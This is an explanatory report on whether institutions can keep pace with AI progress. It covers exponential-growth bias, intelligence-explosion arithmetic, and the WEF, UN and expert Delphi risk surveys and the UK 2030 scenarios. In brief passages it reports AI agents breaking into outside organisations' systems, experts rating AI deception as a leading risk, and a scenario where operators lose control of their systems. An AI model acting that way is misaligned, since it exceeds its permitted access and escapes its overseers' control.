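The calculation behind this claim measures only the growth in training compute, which is not the same as growth in complexity or danger. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the largest known training run had used 341 million petaflops, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations. By early 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra had used 90 billion, about 260 times as much. The World Economic Forum rounded this to 300 and expected the multiple to pass 1,000 by 2026.

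Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a law. If the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they can complete, doubles every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in that time. A model that could do an hour of skilled work when the drafting began would be followed by one that can do about a week's work. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 512-fold, and the later model would be able to do about three months' work.

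Neither figure measures harm. Writing a fraudulent email takes a few minutes, so a fraudster may gain little when the time horizon rises from a week to three months. Breaking into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed may take weeks, so the danger of such attacks could be almost absent for years and then appear within a few months. The number of people harmed also depends on who has the model, what they want and how well others have prepared.

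A law also doesn't have to change as fast as the technology. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a pen or an AI agent. The pacing problem is worse for rules that refer to technical details. If a rule covers every model above a fixed amount of training compute, it may cover one company's best model in the year it passes and dozens of ordinary models a few years later.

Legislators could avoid delay by acting before they know much about the technology, but early rules may block something useful or guard against a harm that would never have happened. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time those effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on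 the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Exponential growth could shorten the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. For example, if a harm becomes visible when a technology reaches a certain size, and control becomes very difficult at 16 times that size, people have four doublings in which to act. That gives them 28 months if the technology doubles every seven months, and 16 months if it doubles every four. A law that takes three years to put in place would arrive too late in both cases.

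But a technology becomes harder to control as its use grows, because people come to rely on it. Adoption by firms is rising much more slowly than time horizons, so lawmakers may have longer to address this dependence than the capability trend suggests. They have less time to address dangers that a few users or a single developer can cause.

### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

The classic evidence for the fourth premise is an experiment that Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, the two psychologists showed people an air pollution index for five consecutive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked some participants to predict the index five years later by intuition, and others to say when it would reach 25,000 if nobody acted to stop it.

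Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 after five more years. In some versions of the experiment, 90 percent of participants gave an answer less than half the correct one, and two thirds gave one less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they saw the numbers as a graph or predicted each year in turn.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the pattern with a formula. If the true growth factor per year is e^b, people extrapolate as though it were

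α × e^(βb)

An unbiased person would have α and β both equal to 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs, while α varied from person to person. In the pollution example, where b is 1, someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would expect the index to grow by 22 percent a year instead of the actual 172 percent, and would predict about 400 for the fifth year.

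Teichman and Zamir report that Hanjo Hamann pointed out two flaws in the original experiment. The numbers didn't follow an exact exponential function, and air pollution needn't grow exponentially, so participants could reasonably have expected it to slow down. Even so, later experiments with other designs have found the same bias. In one, students watched simulated duckweed spread over a pond and estimated when it would cover the surface.

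People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they have relevant training or a reward for accuracy. Advanced students of economics and business still underestimated it, though by less than other students. In one study, raising the maximum reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 made no difference. More data doesn't necessarily help either. People who saw the series 3, 20, 148 did better than people who saw seven numbers covering the same period, probably because the jumps looked bigger.

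How a question presents growth matters more. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students series that shrank exponentially, like the land per person in a growing population. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students answered correctly.

Psychologists tested the bias while real COVID-19 cases were multiplying. For *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) questioned 227 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, excluding those in mathematics, science and engineering. The students had to imagine a country with 974 infections and estimate the number after 30 days. Half of them read that infections grew by 26 percent a day, and the others read that infections doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million.

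| How the question described growth | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent a day | 15,000 | 90 percent |
| Doubling every three days | 256,000 | 67 percent |

Most students in both groups believed that the other participants would guess too low. They knew about the bias and still showed it.

Correcting people's underestimates of exponential growth can also change their views on policy. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by 45.7 percent on average. In a second study, people who first read a short explanation of exponential growth supported social distancing more than people who didn't. In a third, everyone learned the doubling time, but only some had to build up to a 15-day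 estimate in three-day steps. That group's final estimates were 173 percent higher than the others', and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more.

Teichman and Zamir go further and blame the bias for late government responses to COVID-19 and, more tentatively, to climate change. This is plausible but less certain. Their evidence comes mostly from students and members of the public who answered quickly, whereas ministers have advisers and computer models. A minister who understands doubling may still delay a lockdown because it is unpopular and expensive.

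People who follow AI's growth closely mostly see it presented in ways that reduce the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. METR reports doubling times and plots its results on a logarithmic scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, participants underestimated growth less on logarithmic scales than on ordinary ones.

Some evidence suggests that specialists have been surprised anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites forecasting contests begun in 2021 by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters underestimated how fast AI's scores would rise on two difficult tests. AI experts underestimated progress even more. But test scores have a maximum, so they don't grow exponentially for long, and this may not be the same error that Wagenaar and Sagaria found.

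People who have learned not to assume linear growth may also make the opposite mistake and keep projecting exponential growth long after it has begun to level off. The UK government's paper notes that quantitative forecasts often overestimate technological progress as well as underestimate it. The fourth premise is therefore well established for untrained intuition, but much weaker as a claim about what governments will do.

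### AI that speeds up AI and other technologies

The mathematician I. J. Good made the most famous argument for the fifth premise in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) recounts his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

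Good's reasoning shows that improvement could continue without people. It doesn't show that improvement would accelerate, because each new generation might also be harder to design. Suppose the first generation takes a time T to develop, each later generation involves d times as much work as the one before, and the newest machines do that work r times as fast. After n further generations, the time needed for the next one is

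T × (d/r)^n

If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop (T) and each generation doubles the speed of development (r = 2), the pace of growth depends on how much the work multiplies from one generation to the next (d). If the amount of work stays the same, each generation takes half as long as the one before, which produces hyperbolic growth. If the work doubles each time, every generation takes 12 months and growth stays exponential. If it triples, the second generation takes 18 months and the third 27. An intelligence explosion requires r to stay larger than d, and nobody has measured either number well. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI is already helping, but one such change doesn't show how r and d will compare in future.

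The AI researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) were divided over how fast progress would accelerate once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Overall, they didn't expect a sudden explosion, but they gave it too high a probability to ignore. Most thought there was at least about an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. On a different question, the median probability of explosive progress was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within 30 years. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions after two years was 10 percent.

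AI could also speed up other technologies, including dangerous ones. The World Economic Forum's paper notes that scientists worked out about 190,000 protein structures in roughly 60 years, while an AI system predicted around 200 million in 2022 alone. Scientists still have to test those predictions before relying on them for anything important. Similarly, AI might cut the time needed to design a harmful substance from years to days, but someone would still have to obtain materials, make the substance and get it to work. The slowest of these steps would limit how much faster a weapon could be developed.

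### Pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons

An epidemic grows far faster than AI. Lammers and colleagues told participants that American coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Ten doublings take a month at that rate, but more than three years at AI's rate of one every four months. However, an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. If each case infects three others at first, new cases begin to fall once about two thirds of the population is immune. AI also has limits, such as money, chips and electricity, but nobody knows what level of capability they allow. Nor do those limits depend on how much harm AI has already done.

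Climate change is slow and cumulative. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that the total keeps rising even if yearly emissions stop growing. The concentration of carbon dioxide has risen by only about half since before the Industrial Revolution, more than two centuries ago, yet governments have struggled to respond. This is evidence against speed being the main reason institutions fail. They can also be slow to act because action is expensive, or because the people who would pay for it wouldn't be the ones to benefit. AI has some of the same problems, and slower progress alone wouldn't solve them.

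States control the stock of nuclear weapons, which has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 because governments decided to build fewer and dismantle old ones. The explosive material in warheads is hard to produce, so inspectors can keep track of them. Private companies, however, develop most frontier AI, and anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them almost for free. Training a new frontier model is easier to control than copying one, because it requires large data centres and scarce chips. It is harder to persuade people to accept limits on AI than on warheads, because they use AI for ordinary work.

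AI differs from other global risks because private firms are rapidly improving a technology that has many uses and might help to improve itself. Some other dangers grow faster, and others also cross borders. AI's growth rate can't show whether it is more dangerous than a pandemic or a nuclear war. AI may make other risks worse, so the World Economic Forum's distinction between global risks and the forces behind them is useful here.

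### Faster institutions or slower development

If AI improves faster than institutions adapt, people can speed up the institutions or slow down AI. Teichman and Zamir want laws that move governments' decisions about exponential threats away from intuition and towards structured procedures based on evidence and mathematical models. The World Economic Forum's paper recommends that governments be given legal access to technology companies' data on how their systems perform, and that they have the staff and equipment to analyse it.

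Legislators can also agree in advance on what will happen if a measure crosses a threshold, so they don't have to start debating it then. But such a rule needs a measure people trust. The UK government's paper noted that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics of AI, and METR's difficulties with its longest tasks show how quickly a good measure can become unreliable.

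Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Resilience means that hospitals, banks and power grids can withstand an attack or failure and recover, whatever caused it. It has the great advantage of not requiring a correct forecast, but it is weaker against the worst dangers because a society must survive a disaster to learn from it.

Slower development could greatly reduce exponential growth. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven would reduce three years of growth from 512-fold to 35-fold. A one-year pause followed by growth at the old rate would reduce it to 64-fold, but the trend would then continue one year late. Schonger and Sele found that people are particularly bad at judging such differences. They asked students how many infections a country would avoid if cases doubled every eight days instead of every three. The correct answer was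 about 985,000, but the median answer was 82,000, and only 8,600 among students who saw the same rates as percentages.

It is hard to get competitors to slow down together. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane note that more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023 and that the industry carried on regardless. Any company or country could argue that if it slowed down, a less careful rival would take its place.

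In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

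Others opposed a general slowdown. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that a slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A company that delays its own model can deal with a fault it has found, but it can't give legislators more time if its rivals keep going. Amodei's second and third steps address that problem, but Anthropic's immediate commitment, which Altman promised to match, covered only the evaluators.

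## Where does AI rank in surveys of global risks?

Respondents to a World Economic Forum survey ranked AI 30th among 33 global risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. In the first of two similar surveys by the United Nations (2024), it ranked 17th of 28. These surveys rank risks by respondents' perceptions rather than by actual frequency or damage. In a separate survey covering only AI, AI experts assessed 24 risks and thought that some had about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

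### Low over two years, high over ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, released on 14 January 2026, draws on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, academia and other fields. Each respondent picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" in 2026. Respondents also scored the severity of risks for the periods to 2028 and 2036, with 6 or 7 for the most severe.

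"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked eighth for 2026, after missing the top ten a year earlier. It ranked 30th in the two-year outlook and fifth in the ten-year outlook, the largest rise of any risk between the two. A separate entry for other frontier technologies rose only from 33rd to 25th between the same outlooks, while geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons, fell from first to 19th.

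AI can rank eighth for this year and 30th for the next two because opinions are counted differently in the two lists. Only 4 percent of respondents, about 50 people, picked AI as the likeliest crisis of 2026, and that figure would be the same even if the other 1,250 thought AI harmless. A severity ranking is based on everyone's view, so a small group of very worried people can't raise a risk's rank much. The risk in 11th place for 2026 had 2 percent, so AI would have dropped out of the top ten if roughly 25 people had chosen something else.

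The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may expect little harm from AI by 2028 because they consider its dangers distant, or they may already fear those dangers but count them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI can make both worse. The Forum's chapter on conflicts over values describes deepfakes (digitally altered videos, images and recordings) in recent elections in the United States, India, Argentina and elsewhere. Someone who worries about a fake video of a candidate would probably give misinformation a high score, whatever they thought of AI in general.

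One other result favours the first explanation. When asked about each category of risk, 32 percent of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook for technology over the next two years, which the World Economic Forum considers relatively positive. Only 18 percent expected the same over ten years.

AI has had its own entry only since the 2024 edition. Earlier lists included it in a broader category of new technologies, so there is no long series to compare. Its ranks since then have barely moved:

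| Edition | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

The 2026 edition has a chapter called "AI at large" on the long-term dangers of AI. In it, the World Economic Forum examines how AI could affect labour markets, societies and global security over the next decade, including through its military uses. The Forum also expects AI and quantum computing to speed each other up, with effects that could spread from one risk to another.

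A single ten-year rank covers all of these risks, though they could arrive at different times. Mass unemployment depends on wide adoption of AI, whereas an army can buy autonomous weapons without waiting for anyone else.

### How the United Nations scores AI

The United Nations collected 1,786 responses for its first *Global Risk Report* between February and May 2024. It kept 1,111 and discarded the rest, mostly because they were too incomplete. Civil society groups, risk experts and academics made up almost three quarters of the sample. Only 83 respondents answered for member states.

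The United Nations defines the entry "AI and frontier technologies" as the adverse effects of progress in AI and related capabilities, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Inequality and misinformation also have their own entries, which ranked fifth and third in importance respectively, so respondents could again record a fear of AI under more than one entry.

Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). They also rated how severe the impact would be if it happened, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (extremely severe). The United Nations combines the two ratings into an importance score. It doesn't give the formula, but the scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, which is consistent with multiplying the ratings, for a maximum of 49. Adding them would give at most 14.

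AI scored 31.0. A risk rated about 5.6 for both likelihood and severity would get that score, and so would one rated 7 for likelihood and 4.4 for severity, or the reverse. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether respondents thought harm from AI was almost certain but moderate, or less likely but terrible, and the two cases call for different plans.

Multiplying likelihood ratings by severity ratings is also poorly suited to the unlikely but extreme outcomes that worry many people about AI, because the ratings aren't proportional to probabilities or numbers of deaths. A respondent might consider both a one-in-50 chance and a one-in-a-million chance "extremely unlikely" and give each a 1. On the severity scale, the end of civilisation can score at most seven times as much as no impact at all. A disaster rated 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity therefore scores 7, while a nuisance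 rated 7 for likelihood and 2 for severity scores 14.

AI's rank of 17th also depends on small differences in score. The 11 risks ranked 11th to 21st all scored between 30.2 and 32.3. If AI had scored 1.4 points higher, it would have ranked 11th.

AI ranked first on a different measure, the share of respondents who expected a risk to have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity in one to seven years. For AI the share was 42 percent, followed by 41 percent for a new pandemic and 38 percent for a breakdown in cybersecurity. But respondents could choose only one period for each risk. Since 84 percent said that misinformation was already doing such harm, at most 16 percent could place it in the next seven years. AI was therefore the risk most often seen as close but not yet here, which doesn't mean that respondents considered it the most urgent.

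To measure preparedness, the United Nations asked each respondent about five randomly chosen risks. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well multilateral institutions, such as the UN, could identify each risk before it became a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage if it happened. The preparedness score is the average of the three ratings. Because each person rated only five of the 28 risks, about 200 people rated AI.

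| Average rating out of 7 | Identify | Reduce | Mitigate | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| All 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Respondents thought these institutions could limit the damage from AI about as well as the damage from an average risk. They were much less confident that anyone would foresee it. AI had the eighth-lowest preparedness score, tied with two other risks when rounded to one decimal place. The United Nations listed it among 11 "global vulnerabilities", which are risks of high importance and low preparedness.

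### Four futures for the UN

The same report contains four scenarios for the years to 2050. The UN Futures Lab wrote them using the survey's results, existing scenario methods and data from a computer model at the University of Denver. Each has a different level of international cooperation and a different crisis:

- In "Breakdown", cooperation collapses, ice shelves disintegrate and the sea floods major coastal cities. Countries and companies with satellites and AI can protect their own people, and they use that advantage to gain power.
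- In "Status quo", a convincing fake video shows a country preparing for war against an ally. States wall off their networks, and governments pour money into data centres and frontier technology.
- In "Progress", governments handle a new pandemic together and learn to share data, which lays the groundwork for governing frontier technologies internationally.
- In "Breakthrough", states and companies resolve a worldwide cybersecurity failure within hours. They go on to work together on AI and quantum computing.

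The scenarios show how a failure in one area could spread to others, but they offer little help in planning for the speed of AI progress. AI is a tool in all four scenarios and doesn't cause the crisis in any of them, unless the fake video counts as a cause. It also improves at the same rate in each. Only cooperation varies by design, and more of it always leads to a better world, so planners can't use these scenarios to examine whether strong cooperation would still be enough if AI advanced much faster than expected.

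### What changed by 2026

For the second report, published on 15 September 2026, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries. It says that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply". Inaction on climate change still ranked as the most important of the 28 risks.

In 2024, AI ranked among the top ten risks in East and South-East Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, AI-related risks have now entered the top ten in Europe and North America.

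Respondents still considered multilateral institutions least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) gives AI's rank for preparedness as 24th of 28. Counted the same way, AI ranked 21st in 2024. Geoengineering disasters fell from 22nd to 27th, but cybersecurity rose from 27th to 26th and the concentration of power through technology rose from 23rd to 22nd. These changes are too small and mixed to show that institutions became less prepared for technological risks in general, especially as so few people rate each risk.

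War moved up 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to do harm, the biggest rise of any risk. Xinhua also lists a financial crisis, a supply chain collapse and a breakdown in cybersecurity among the risks that rose sharply, but not AI. Respondents had apparently become more worried about AI without expecting it to do harm much sooner relative to other risks.

### What AI experts fear

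General surveys can't show which dangers people have in mind when they rate "AI". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts in a Delphi study. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies.

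The study had three rounds in late 2025. Experts could revise their ratings anonymously between rounds, so that junior researchers would feel less pressure to agree with senior ones. They also explained their ratings in writing, which helps when people disagree only because they understood a definition differently.

Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. For each risk, they spread their probability across five levels of harm over the five years to late 2030, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. For example, answers of 10, 20, 25, 25 and 20 percent for the five levels give a mean severity of 3.25 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' answers for each risk.

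They asked about two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies carry on as they are and add no further protection against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95 percent confidence interval) | Chance with mitigations |
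|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5 percent (16.9 to 26.4) | 12 percent |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6 percent (12.0 to 21.6) | 7 percent |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent (15.1 to 27.5) | 12 percent |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0 percent (12.1 to 24.8) | 11 percent |
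| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 percent (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10 percent |

The order within this group means little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The experts' estimates of the effect of mitigation are more informative. They thought that cost-effective measures would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers but leave most of the danger from concentrated power. One expert's reason was that the organisations building AI are also best placed to profit from it. The study did not define the measures, though, so one respondent may have imagined a strict international treaty and another a few new safety tests.

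Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with mitigations, all 24 had at least a 5 percent chance. But the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina, for example, caused over $100 billion in damage. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe was much higher, at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses.

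Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these three kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to imagine. They also note that participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated only a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance, by 2030, of disasters that could kill 800 million people. The two groups were estimating different events, so comparing their estimates can't show which group is right.

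Adding the percentages together would also be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if they all happened together or not at all. The experts never estimated this combined chance, and many of the risks overlap. An AI-designed virus, for instance, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

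All the experts, whatever their specialism, also listed the three risks that concerned them most. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 percent of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8 percent, concentration of power on 23.5 percent, and disinformation and influence on 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality tied at 21.6 percent.

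Specialists and the wider group agreed about weapons and concentrated power but differed on some other risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns but 20th in specialists' severity ratings. False information and competition between developers were in the specialists' top five but not the wider group's. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

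This comparison between specialists and generalists is rough, because the whole panel included the specialists and the two questions were different. Specialists' estimates may also be biased upward, since someone who already believes that AI-assisted bioweapons are a serious threat is more likely to spend a career studying them. If that is true in most fields, asking only specialists would raise the estimates for nearly all 24 risks.

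### How a rank can mislead

AI's rank can change even if people's views of AI stay the same. In the 2024 UN survey, biorisks ranked 11th and a new pandemic 12th. The United Nations reports that by 2026 these two had fallen in importance more than any other risk. If both had dropped below AI while every other score stayed the same, AI would have risen from 17th to 15th.

Severity scores avoid this problem. In the World Economic Forum's survey, extreme weather dropped from second to fourth over two years and pollution from sixth to ninth. The Forum notes that the severity scores of all the environmental risks also fell, so respondents had become less concerned about them in the short term. AI's rise of one place over ten years doesn't by itself show whether respondents have become more concerned about it.

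AI's rank also depends on how a survey divides up its list of risks. In the World Economic Forum's question about 2026, 4 percent of respondents chose AI, 7 percent misinformation and 3 percent cyber insecurity. A single entry called "digital dangers" might have received all 14 percent and tied for second place with armed conflict. The United Nations listed "technology-driven power concentration" separately from AI, so its AI entry leaves out a risk that experts in the Delphi study rated among the most serious AI risks.

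The results also depend on who answers. People in Europe and North America made up 46 percent of the 2024 UN sample but make up only about 14 percent of the world's population. The World Economic Forum found that respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons among the ten worst risks for the next decade, although respondents as a whole did not. Its sample went from about 1,500 people in the 2024 edition to just over 900 in 2025 and more than 1,300 in 2026. A shift of one or two places between editions could easily reflect a different group of respondents.

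The organisers acknowledge much of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) quotes the UN's statement that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". Saeri and colleagues similarly describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. Unlike an importance score of 31, which is not a prediction, their percentages are specific enough to check after 2030, provided people can agree on whether AI caused a given loss.

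Perceptions are still worth measuring because they affect what governments do. The United Nations argues that they help institutions set priorities and determine how much support a policy gets. But officials may mistake the attention a risk receives for evidence of how dangerous it is. According to allAfrica, the UN cautions that an environmental risk that slips down the list may have become less visible but no less dangerous, and that less visible problems often lose funding. AI's rank of 30th over two years could likewise be a poor guide to the danger and still influence how much a government spends on addressing it.

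### Does the timing fit AI's speed?

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person more than four months of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, it would reach about three weeks of work. It is hard to expect harm to grow in step with this measure and still rank AI 30th for the period to 2028 but fifth for the period to 2036.

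But harm may not grow at the same rate as success on test tasks. Some dangers depend on adoption, and others may appear only once AI passes a certain level of ability. If a serious danger required six more doublings, it would arrive in two years at the faster rate and three and a half years at the slower one. If it required 12, it would arrive in four years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

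Most of those dates fall between the World Economic Forum's two outlooks. A respondent who expected AI to cause a disaster in 2030 could reasonably give it a low score for the period to 2028 and a high one for the period to 2036. The other surveys cover more of this gap. For the worst risks, the Delphi panel estimated about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe by late 2030, and 42 percent of the UN's respondents expected widespread harm between 2025 and 2031. The three surveys are therefore more compatible than AI's ranks of 30th, 17th and fifth suggest.

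AI's persistently low two-year rank is harder to explain. AI ranked 29th in the 2024 edition's two-year outlook, which ran to 2026, and 30th in the 2026 edition's. Yet METR's estimates rose about 100-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released shortly before the 2026 edition. Perhaps other risks became more severe at the same rate, or respondents correctly saw that greater ability had not yet caused much harm. Respondents may also expect the danger to arrive at a fixed date. If that date was ten years away in 2024, it would still be eight years away in 2026, too far to affect the two-year ranking. In that case, AI should start climbing the two-year list before long. If it is still around 30th in several years while its ten-year rank remains high, respondents are probably moving the date back with each survey.

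Respondents to all three surveys answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The Delphi study took place in late 2025, and the World Economic Forum published its results in January 2026. The UN's report came out in September, but its respondents answered between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The sharp rise in concern that the UN reported therefore can't be a reaction to those disclosures, and a survey taken in September might have found a larger rise.

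The UN published its survey results nearly five months after the last response came in, which is longer than the four months AI's time horizon has recently taken to double.

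## How did the UK government build its AI scenarios for 2030?

In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science listed the factors most likely to shape AI's future, combined extreme outcomes for these factors, discarded the combinations that made no sense and asked experts to vote on the rest. It rewrote the resulting scenarios in 2026. Officials use them to find where a policy would fail, so the scenarios have to be plausible and different from one another, but they don't have to come true.

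### From 27 questions to five futures

The Government Office for Science wrote the first set of scenarios quickly, to be ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. It published short versions that October in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). The full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

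The office combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for breaking a problem into several factors and checking which outcomes can occur together. It began with 27 open questions, such as whether AI would improve itself and how much global conflict there would be, and grouped them under five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.

The office then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five factors, which gave 32 possible combinations. For access, for example, big technology companies might control most AI in 2030, or many start-ups and open-source developers might offer it. The office called this either-or choice unrealistic but needed it to keep the list short enough to work through.

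The next step was to compare each outcome with every outcome of the other four factors, which makes 40 pairs, and look for pairs that couldn't plausibly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors each have two possible outcomes. For example, if experts decided that people would never rely heavily on weak AI, they would rule out every combination with low capability and high use. A few such exclusions are enough to cut the 32 combinations to the 13 that the office kept.

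Checking outcomes two at a time can miss combinations of three that make no sense together, even though each pair is plausible. The check also depends on judgement about a technology that often surprises its developers, so a combination that seemed incoherent in 2023 could still happen.

Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The office wrote a narrative for each and scored it from 1 to 5 on every factor, so outcomes no longer had to be extreme. The five were "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints".

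The vote was meant to produce a varied set of scenarios, but the final set was less varied than intended. The two scenarios with the most open access scored 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most tightly controlled access scored 4 or 5, so officials couldn't use the set to examine AI that was both open and safe, or both closed and dangerous. No scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation.

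### The 2026 revision

For the new set, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Thirteen government bodies joined the workshops, and the outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle. The office kept the old factors, with some changes, and separated jobs from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from whether it replaces them. That made six:

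- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and where it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their models.
- **Security:** whether AI does what its operators intend, and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people and firms use AI, and how much they let it do alone.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly replaces workers or helps them.
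- **Global cooperation:** whether states agree on rules or race one another.

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations. The office again describes five of them, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
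| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good, since 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scores are also relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. (An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for distribution instead of 3.)

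The scenarios describe these worlds:

- In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, but organisations limit what it may do alone. A fall in the AI market holds back the economy for a while, and most of the people who lose jobs are junior staff.
- In Open Frontier, anyone can download models that nearly match the best commercial ones, and Chinese systems become standard outside the United States and Europe. Criminals use AI to run cyberattacks lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems.
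- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. Dangerous incidents lead allies to agree on safety standards. The economy booms and wages rise.
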